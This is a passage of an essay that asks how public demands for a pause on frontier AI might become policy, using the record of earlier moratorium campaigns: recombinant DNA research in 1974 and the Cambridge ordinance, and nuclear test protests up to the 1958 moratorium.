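# Public Demands for an AI Pause and Their Effect on Policy: The Record of Earlier Moratorium Campaigns

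## What counts as a public demand turning into policy

An AI pause is a halt to the development of artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability or computing power until developers meet stated conditions, such as providing evidence that the systems are safe. Campaign groups, scientists and many ordinary people have asked governments for one since 2023. They mostly want to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since the 1950s, people have made similar demands for a moratorium (a temporary halt) or a permanent ban on nuclear tests, gene-splicing experiments, landmines, genetically modified crops and weapons that pick their own targets. Some of those campaigns led to a treaty, but others achieved little beyond a sympathetic vote.

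Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, yet no country has a law that pauses it. Governments may not care what the public thinks, but they could just as well need more time to act. Citizens began campaigning against nuclear tests in the 1950s, and governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until the 1990s. The public may also have already had an effect that falls short of a law. Choosing between these explanations requires some agreement on what counts as an effect and some idea of what would have happened without the campaign.

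### From demand to effect

Saying that a campaign "worked" can mean anything from a softer tone in a president's speeches to a treaty that states obey. The list below ranks the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024). Cortright is both a peace scholar and a participant in the movement. He helped create the anti-war network Win Without War, and police once arrested him at a protest at the Nevada nuclear test site.

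| Rung | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Leaders feel they have to answer the demand | Ronald Reagan toned down his language on nuclear weapons as the campaign for a nuclear freeze grew |
| Bill or resolution | Legislators vote on the demand | The US House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in 1983, and it bound nobody |
| Voluntary halt | Whoever carries on the activity stops, and may restart at will | The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests on its own initiative in 1985 |
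| Binding domestic rule | A law or order in force obliges people to stop | A US law of 1992 stopped American nuclear tests for nine months |
| Signed treaty | Governments agree on a text and sign it | More than 180 countries have signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
| Ratified treaty | A state completes its own legal steps to accept the treaty | The US Senate refused to approve the test ban in 1999 |
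| Treaty in force | Enough states have ratified for the treaty to bind them | The test ban has not got this far |
| Treaty obeyed | The parties comply, and can tell whether the others do | No such duty exists yet under the test ban, though 321 monitoring stations already watch for explosions |

Campaigns do not always move through the stages of policy in order. The test ban has a working verification system, which lets states detect violations by others, and most countries act as if the ban were binding. Authorities can also stop an activity without passing a law against it, by withholding approvals. Europe kept out new genetically modified crops for several years through this kind of de facto moratorium.

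The level of policy a campaign achieves is also a poor guide to how much of the activity stops. A binding rule can be only a partial concession if it meets the most visible part of a demand and leaves the rest of the activity legal. The 1963 test ban prohibited the atmospheric explosions that had frightened people, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground.

In the United States, a campaign can persuade a president to sign a treaty and the signature may still have no legal force at home, because ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate voted against the test ban in 1999, and Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, notes that many regarded the vote as the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. *Brakeman or booster?*, an analysis of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, found that the strength of conservative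 treaty sceptics in the Senate was one of the factors that had helped to bring down arms control since the end of the Cold War.

### How protest reaches officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf spent his early career studying whether anti-nuclear protest changed American policy. Most theories of international cooperation had assumed that leaders chose their own goals and the public only constrained them. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), he argued that citizens can also push a government towards wanting a deal with its rival. Looking back in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he described the ways this can happen.

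Public demands most obviously become policy through elections. Protesters change public opinion, or make an issue matter more to voters, and politicians adjust because they fear losing their seats. Campaigns that work this way are called grassroots campaigns, because their pressure comes mainly from members of the public. Michael Heaney, who studies protest movements, writes that grassroots groups such as SANE had begun mobilizing against nuclear weapons by the late 1950s. By the 1960s, SANE and another group, Women Strike for Peace, had helped bring arms control into national electoral politics, using the risks of nuclear weapons to divide public opinion.

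A public demand can also become policy through elite allies, such as legislators, officials, scientists or governments who take it up inside the institutions that decide. The protest may not change anyone's mind, but it strengthens people who already wanted the policy and were losing the argument in their own department or committee. The fight over the MX missile, a ten-warhead weapon of the early 1980s, shows how this works and how little control the protesters have over it. Activists wanted Congress to cancel the missile. Some members of Congress, including Al Gore, instead offered the White House their votes for it in return for a more serious effort at arms talks. According to Cortright, disarmament groups rejected the trade, but by late 1983 the administration had accepted proposals from Congress for a more flexible negotiating position.

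Officials may also adopt an idea because they find it persuasive. Randall Forsberg, a researcher who inspired much of the freeze campaign, ran an institute that supplied officials with analysis and drafted proposals the public could rally behind. Knopf distinguishes persuasion through analysis from moral argument, which he thinks was the main influence in the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. He also speculates that when protest puts arms control on the agenda, governments have to hold meetings and write briefing papers, and leaders may learn about nuclear danger in the process.

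Knopf found that protest mattered most before serious negotiations began. Sometimes it forced the government to act but didn't determine how. The freeze campaign never got its freeze, but the Reagan administration began talks with the Soviets earlier than it had planned. At other times protest made one particular proposal a priority, as it did with a test ban under President Eisenhower, who preferred schemes such as "Atoms for Peace". Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms. They could help again at the end by working with a sympathetic president to get a treaty through the Senate.

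If that pattern carries over, people who want an AI pause would have the least say over its terms, as Knopf's protesters did in their campaigns. That would be a problem because the terms make up much of the demand: which models the pause covers, who checks compliance, and what has to be true before work resumes.

Knopf's evidence has limits. In a companion article, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he ran a statistical test on American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest contributed significantly to it. But willingness to talk is only a small policy change, and the test covers one country in one period. Knopf also discloses that he marched in the freeze protests and, as an intern, helped organize opposition to the MX missile.

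Other scholars put more weight on whether a protest has outside support. Marco Giugni, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, compares three models of how protest changes policy. In one, a movement changes policy only when it also has political allies, public support, or both. Much of the newer work tends to agree. Cortright (2025), in *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements*, compares three American movements and treats street protest and conventional politics as able to strengthen each other.

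A country's political system matters too. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, argues that researchers have studied what movements achieve extensively but still have weak theories of how they achieve it, and he limits his own theory to western industrialized democracies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank sceptical of disarmament campaigns, goes further and concludes that such activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. This is a problem for a demand that two rivals stop at the same time when only one of them has to face its protesters in elections.

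### Whether policy follows opinion at all

If governments followed the polls, majority support for slowing AI would be enough to change policy even without protests. Political scientists used to think the United States came close to this, because several studies had found that federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time.

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), objected that such a match proves little, because policy might follow the rich or the lobbies and the majority might happen to agree with them. To test this, they assembled 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated what middle-income and affluent people wanted, recorded where the major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change came about. They then used a single statistical model to estimate how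 much each group's wishes mattered, holding the others constant. Economic elites and business groups had a substantial independent effect, while average citizens and mass membership groups had little or none.

The authors called their test "tentative and preliminary", but newspapers and websites took the result to mean that America is an oligarchy. Their "affluent" are people at the 90th percentile of income. Gilens (2012) uses this definition in *Affluence and Influence* because ordinary surveys reach too few of the truly rich to measure what they want.

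The main criticism is that the two income groups mostly want the same things. The Manhattan Institute points out that in Gilens and Page's own data the correlation between middle-class and affluent preferences is 0.78, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. A model that separates the influence of two such similar groups relies on the small share of questions where they differ. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examines the questions where a majority of one group wanted a change and a majority of the other did not. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), they found that the groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time and that when they disagreed "the rich win only a little more often than the middle". Gilens replies that a simple count of majorities treats a change that barely more than half of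 a group supports the same as one that nearly everyone in it wants, although the first has much worse prospects because American government is biased towards leaving things as they are.

In *Relative policy support and coincidental representation*, Peter Enns calls the result of this overlap "coincidental representation". If the middle class and the affluent want the same policy, the middle class gets its way even when officials listen only to the affluent. On most questions, this is hard to distinguish from officials responding to the middle class. Enns goes further in a May 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* He says that the data do not show policymakers ignoring average citizens, that there is strong evidence that policy responds to the public, and that more political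 engagement could in theory make it respond more.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the rich and the middle class, but they do not show that majority support is enough to change policy. In the same data, the correlation between either income group's preferences and policy change is only about 0.20. Most proposals for change fail, including popular ones, and a pause on frontier AI is a very large change. None of this measures protest, however. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast gives a politician much less reason to act than someone who will vote on the issue.

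### Counterfactual influence

When a campaign demands a policy, such as a treaty, and the policy follows, the useful measure of the campaign's effect is its counterfactual influence. This is the probability of the policy given the campaign, minus its probability had there been no campaign.

> influence = P(policy with campaign) − P(policy without campaign)

If the treaty had a 30% chance with the protests and would have had a 20% chance without them, the protests added 10 percentage points. In a hundred versions of history with the protests, thirty would end in a treaty, and about twenty of those treaties would have come anyway, assuming that protest never wrecks a treaty that would otherwise have succeeded. So even once the treaty is signed, the chance that the protests made the difference is only about one in three. It is therefore too strong to say that the protests caused the treaty,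 but also wrong to say that they did nothing.

An event that happened was not necessarily certain beforehand, just as a winning lottery ticket was not certain to win. People often mistakenly set the first number at 100% because the treaty happened, which would credit the same protests with 80 points.

A campaign's measured effect also depends on which rung is measured. If protest raises the chance of talks from 40% to 60%, and half of all talks end in a treaty with or without protest, the chance of a treaty rises from 20% to 30%. The campaign has then added 20 percentage points to the chance of talks and 10 to the chance of a treaty, so two historians could report different figures for its effect without disagreeing. If Knopf is right that protest mainly affects the agenda, its influence should usually shrink in this way on the higher rungs.

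The second probability is the harder one to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. The American withdrawal from Iraq is an example. More than ten million people marched against the invasion on a single day in February 2003, and it went ahead. In 2007 both houses of Congress voted for a timetable to bring the troops home, but President Bush vetoed it, and a later attempt got only 53 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The last troops left in December 2011. Cortright recalls that a White House official phoned to thank him and other activists, and said the withdrawal would not have been possible without them.

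That may be true, but by Cortright's own account, political leaders in Baghdad refused to let a residual American force stay, Bush signed an agreement in 2008 for complete withdrawal by the end of 2011, and Barack Obama then followed that timeline. Given those facts, withdrawal seems fairly likely even without an anti-war movement. Cortright can reply that the movement helped to elect a president who held to the deadline while generals urged him to drop it. That is a reasonable case that the movement had some influence, but it doesn't show how much. The thank-you call is weak evidence of how much, because it came from an office whose job was to maintain relations with activist groups.

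### Why people remember the successes

A campaign that ends in a treaty leaves behind more documents and activists' accounts than one that fizzles out, though the failed campaign may have been just as bold. Busby, in *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy*, warns that it is easy to romanticize protest and to credit success to the boldest tactics or the cleverest networks, but that such stories cannot explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

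This selection bias can badly distort the record. If forty campaigns demand a halt to something and eight get a binding rule, the success rate is one in five. If nearly all the books are about those eight, a reader will come away thinking that such campaigns usually win. Some of the eight would have got their rule without a campaign, so giving the campaigns credit for all eight adds a second error. The campaigns that people cite as precedents for an AI pause, such as those against nuclear tests and landmines, are famous partly because they ended in government restrictions. The nuclear freeze is a valuable case because it had enormous public support but never became policy.

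Campaigns can also get too little credit. When a society gives up a technology early, people later tend to assume it had no future anyway, and they forget whoever opposed it. Activists can miss their own results too. In 1987 the German Greens invited Cortright to a conference on the new treaty that would remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. They had fought those missiles for years but had failed to stop NATO from deploying them in 1983, and they were glum because they thought they had lost. He told them to celebrate the treaty and claim it as their own.

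## Recombinant DNA: the research moratorium of 1974 and the Cambridge vote

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop doing certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. Experts also ended most of the moratorium seven months later. The public became involved afterwards, most forcefully in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council passed a law in 1977 setting safety rules for the research. A few other towns and two states also passed laws, but Congress did not, and no treaty limited the research.

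### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often from different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the basic experiment. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher removes a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with fragments of DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the plasmids take up a piece of frog DNA. The researcher puts these back into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides. The foreign DNA is less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's total, but a bacterium with the right human gene can make a human protein, such as insulin.

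The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a researcher gave *E. coli* a gene from a cancer-causing virus and the bacteria escaped, the gene might spread to people and animals. Nobody had seen this happen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) called for the moratorium and said they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

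### From a letter to federal guidelines

The first warning came from scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, who voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and ask it to consider the danger. The academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and its eleven members published the Berg letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

They asked colleagues to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that such bacteria did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only for caution in putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

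The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 moratorium as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it. Compliance was probably easier because the halt covered only part of the field, a review was due within months, and only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work.

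About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the research. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers there, told Michigan Public (2025) that danger was the reason for the meeting but that most participants were excited about doing the work. The participants agreed that most of it should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The organizers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of risk and listed experiments that scientists should still defer. These included splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

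The new NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended and took until December to agree on draft rules. Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee's chairman phoned him with the good news, then returned to his colleagues looking crushed and told them, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." Many scientists resented the plan for a hearing because NIH had no duty to consult anyone about conditions on its own grants. Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

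The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required containment for the others, through physical barriers and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work in airtight cabinets, through glove ports |
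| EK1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 and EK3 | K-12 that scientists have weakened further, with data to show that it is unlikely to survive an escape |

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) notes that the original guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the work they funded. Private companies could ignore them, but most complied.

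Public pressure had already had a small effect. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, even though he knew someone might sue. He says he hurried because the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and because opponents in several communities were threatening to get the research regulated or banned locally.

### The Cambridge hearings

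Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the riskier experiments, and some of its biologists objected. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly, the Boston Phoenix, put the dispute on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called a public hearing for 23 June, which happened to be the day NIH issued its guidelines.

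Residents packed City Hall for the hearing. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, high school students opened it by singing "This Land is Your Land", and professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) testified. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Vellucci as warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, but after a second hearing on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of activist scientists in Boston, calls it a "good faith" moratorium, and Time reports that the two universities agreed to it at the council's request, so it seems more like a voluntary halt under threat than a binding rule. It covered only work at the P3 and P4 levels. Science for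 the People complained that less restricted experiments were continuing at both universities and might be just as dangerous. The group wanted a national moratorium on all splicing between organisms that do not naturally exchange genes.

The council later extended the halt by three months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days, and Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that he got 30. The halt lasted seven months in all, about as long as the moratorium that the Berg letter began. Harvard researchers told Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, that because of the halt they lost a discovery to a team at the University of California, which made it in the spring of 1977.

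### The citizens' review board

In July the council had also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He explained his choice of members in a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan rejected that too, because the issue had reached the city through a quarrel among scientists and he doubted he could find qualified ones who had not taken sides. He also saw a problem in letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

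He appointed nine residents, none of them a research scientist. They included a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes. Hayes sold heating oil and was chairing the board by the time it reported. The board had to decide whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, demand laboratory plans and question the universities' safety committees.

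The members heard roughly 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, the scientists campaigned. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, remembers setting up counters in the street and bringing council representatives into the laboratories. At a market in Kendall Square, people argued for the research at one booth and against it at another.

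In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. On 7 February Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci then joined the other eight councilors in voting for the board's version, and filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it. Councilor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighboring town.

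The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal guidelines in several ways:

- It applied to everyone in the city, including private companies.
- It banned any experiment that NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria.
- Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses.
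- A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.
- If NIH later relaxed the containment rules for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval.

The public probably had a large counterfactual influence on the Cambridge ordinance, which was binding. It is hard to see how the city would have passed it without the hearings, since no federal agency was offering to regulate private laboratories and Harvard was unlikely to ask the city to inspect its own. But the residents had elite allies in the dissenting biologists and the mayor, and the ordinance gave campaigners only part of what they wanted. Science for the People had asked for a broad halt, whereas the council ended the existing halt and allowed most of the research under supervision. Time reports that most scientists "breathed a sigh of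 relief".

Princeton in New Jersey, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Berkeley and Emeryville in California also made the NIH guidelines mandatory. New York State and Maryland passed their own laws. Other places, including Ann Arbor in Michigan, debated local rules but did not adopt them.

The Cambridge rules lasted, and in 1981, when the biotechnology company Biogen was planning to move to the city, the council extended them to commercial manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports a vote of 8 to 1, with only Vellucci against, and an amendment that required companies to help pay for enforcement. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the rules around Boston, describes how local power then grew. In the mid-1980s a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, sued to overturn a separate Cambridge ban on toxic chemicals that it was studying for the Defense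 Department. The state's highest court ruled for the city and confirmed that local health authorities could be stricter than federal law.

The ordinance did not drive the industry away either, or do the damage that many scientists had predicted. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the country's strictest biosafety ordinance helped to anchor biotechnology in Cambridge. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, this was likely because clear rules reassured lenders and property developers that laboratories were a safe long-term investment. But companies also had a strong reason to stay near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were, so the ordinance may deserve only a small part of the credit.

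### Why Congress passed nothing

Asilomar had drawn national attention, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing and complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". His first response, a bill to create a commission to study breakthroughs like recombinant DNA, passed the Senate in 1976 but died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017).

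Members of Congress introduced between 12 and 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, depending on the count. Some proposed a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, and others proposed a system of licenses. The two bills that got furthest cleared their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. Kennedy's Senate bill would have created an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-biologists, to license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that the bill also included fines of up to $10,000 a day. The House bill of 1978 was much milder. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes it as a two-year interim measure to extend the NIH safety requirements to private work.

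Scientists' lobbying was one reason. Many researchers had at first wanted a federal law because it might replace the differing rules that Cambridge and other towns were starting to write. They turned against Kennedy's bill when they saw how much power it gave to laypeople. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* in August 1977 that the biologist Harlyn Halvorson had brought together more than two dozen scientific groups. The groups wanted control to stay with the federal health department and with local committees where researchers held many of the seats.

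Harvard lobbied especially hard, forming a group called "Friends of DNA" with two other universities. The group hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard mainly wanted federal rules to override local ones, and it withdrew its support from an early House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. Kennedy defended towns' right to set stricter rules. By June 1978, according to Chira, influential senators would not accept his position and aides were hearing that he might drop the bill. Local rules had made a national law harder to pass, because any bill had to settle whether rules like Cambridge's would stand.

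New evidence also made the danger look smaller. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Sullivan wrote in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of those who had first raised the alarm now believed the research could be completely safe and were lobbying against the strictest proposals. Fredrickson admits that the original discussions had lacked experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely an epidemic was.

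Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no program to assess the risks. The program did come late, as NIH did not propose a plan for one until April 1979. The Falmouth finding also applied to only one strain of bacteria, but about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technology's commercial promise also mattered. By 1978 scientists could make human insulin in bacteria, which offered a cheaper replacement for insulin from animals. The timing weakens this explanation for the bills' failure, because Genentech announced its insulin only in September 1978, when Kennedy's bill had been stuck for a year. The prospect of profit was also a reason to pass a law, since companies stood to gain most from the research and the guidelines didn't cover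 them. The lobbying and the fight over local rules seem to explain more. The new evidence then gave legislators a respectable reason to drop the matter, which may be why even the mild House bill failed.

### How the guidelines loosened

NIH began relaxing its own rules soon afterwards. The revision of December 1978 lowered containment levels in general and exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous. In January 1980 NIH reduced the physical precautions for some K-12 work, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. The NIH committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a different version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

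An environmental lobbyist accused NIH of softening the guidelines early to get ahead of Congress. NIH denied it and said the proposals predated the bills then under debate. In any case, the organizers of Asilomar had said from the start that precautions should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. By 1983, Talbot could report more than ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard.

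As the rules loosened, the public gained seats on the committees that administered them. The NIH advisory committee began with only scientists. After the 1978 revision, at least 6 of its 25 voting members had to come from fields such as law, public health and the environment, and each institution's safety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the community. Fredrickson presents these changes partly as concessions to settle conflict with environmental groups, one of which had sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Campaigners therefore also had some national influence, though mainly over procedure.

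Each country set its own rules. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, said that every country with the scientific capability had begun work on safeguards after Asilomar. The Americans wrote a detailed code, while the British preferred minimum rules that could develop case by case. Governments never negotiated a treaty to restrict the experiments, and European campaigners had to start almost from the beginning when they opposed genetically modified crops in the 1990s.

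### Whether self-restraint worked

Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, told the audience that people remember the original meeting as a model of responsible self-government, a needless interruption of good science, or an elitist attempt to avoid regulation (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025).

Supporters of the first view can point out that the scientists stopped before anyone was harmed, and that their four levels of containment grew into the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. But by Fredrickson's account, their self-restraint was already weakening within about a year of Asilomar, and it lasted longer only because NIH attached conditions to its grants.

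Two of the best-known critics, the historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, argued that scientists had defined the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory safety, and that this helped keep the decisions in scientific hands. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes another historian, Charles Weiner, as saying that Asilomar left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and dealt with "the means, not the ends". Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually bred distrust.

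The critics are right that scientists kept control. Fredrickson himself writes that guidelines better protected scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments, and scientists later lobbied against a commission with a lay majority. It is less clear that they called the moratorium to keep the public out, since they published their worries in a leading journal and invited reporters to Asilomar, and the resulting headlines helped bring Congress into the matter.

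The 2025 meeting was twice as large as the first and much more varied, with artists, ethicists and Indigenous organizations among the participants. It produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was a step backwards, because the scientists of 1975 had promised to restrain themselves and NIH could turn a promise into rules, whereas those who signed an entreaty only asked other people to act. That seems right but incomplete. NIH could enforce the promise of 1975 mainly because it paid for most of the research. It had no such power over private companies, whose compliance stayed voluntary except in places like Cambridge.

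## Nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963: fallout protests and the partial test ban

Nuclear testing had already done harm before governments paused it, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments before anyone was hurt. By the mid-1950s American, Soviet and British bomb tests were spreading radioactive dust around the world, and a protest movement formed against them. The three governments voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, but testing resumed in 1961. In 1963 they signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they continued testing underground for about three decades.

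### Fallout and strontium-90

Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles or falls with rain. A bomb that goes off near the ground also sucks up soil or coral, which mixes with the remains of the bomb. The heavier particles land within hours, but the finest can stay in the upper atmosphere for years and come down thousands of miles away.

Strontium-90 frightened people most. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk, and growing children build it into their bones and teeth. It has a half-life of about 29 years and irradiates the bone around it, which can cause bone cancer and leukemia.

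The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. According to Time's *The Atom*, the physicist Edward Teller and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby called the dangers highly exaggerated. A government study finished in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. That would be a large number of deaths, even though the risk to any one person in a country of about 180 million was small.

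### How the protest grew

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes a military analysis which found that such a bomb made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. Ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, some 85 miles away. The crew became ill and one man died. In Japan, a petition against hydrogen bombs that began among Tokyo housewives collected tens of millions of signatures.

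Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests on 2 April. But the idea of a halt had reached the White House before the public outcry. A government *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) records that on 5 February, three weeks before Bravo, an AEC commissioner had proposed a moratorium on large tests. President Eisenhower was interested. In May he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and said a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. His officials advised against it, and in June he agreed.

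In 1956, public campaigning may have made a halt to testing less likely. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to testing, partly at the urging of the magazine editor Norman Cousins. The State Department was recommending a moratorium at about the same time. The Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* argues that Eisenhower rejected the moratorium because he was unwilling to champion something Stevenson had proposed first.

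The protest became much better organized in 1957. The missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer issued an appeal in April, and in June the chemist Linus Pauling published a petition for a complete ban. Some 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, and within months it had 11,000 signatures from around the world. In response, the weapons scientists Teller and Ernest Lawrence went to see Eisenhower on 24 June. Two days later, Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years.

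In November Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Its first newspaper advertisement, which Cousins wrote and 48 prominent Americans signed, called on all countries to stop testing at once. In the spring of 1958 four Americans took direct action by setting sail for the Pacific test site in a small boat, the *Golden Rule*. The State Department wrote to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that boats from other countries were likely to follow unless the government stopped this one.

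Scientists in St. Louis measured children's exposure to fallout by asking families to send in baby teeth, which they tested for strontium-90. Children born in 1963 had 50 times as much as children born in 1950, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The moratorium of 1958

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, invited the West to do the same. The timing suited the Soviets because they had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", as Eisenhower pointed out in his reply, which is summarized in the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The United States was about to begin a big series of its own, so it would look like the country preventing a halt to testing.

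On 26 April John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, met senior advisers to discuss nuclear testing. He sent the president a record of the meeting with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958). Dulles said that unless the government soon showed that it supported reducing arms, it might "lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom" over the next few years. He asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". Strauss thought testing was a false issue and doubted that a halt would do much for world opinion. James Killian, the president's science adviser, said the United States would be ahead in warheads by the end of the year and questioned the need for five more years of tests to make marginal improvements.

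Dulles followed up on 30 April by telling Eisenhower in a State Department memorandum that "the slight military gains appear to be outweighed by the political losses". He recommended offering to suspend tests on condition that inspections followed. He also passed on a suggestion that if the United States resumed testing, it could do so underground or at very high altitude, where the explosions would not "pollute the atmosphere". So five years before the treaty, officials knew they could address the fallout without ending the tests.

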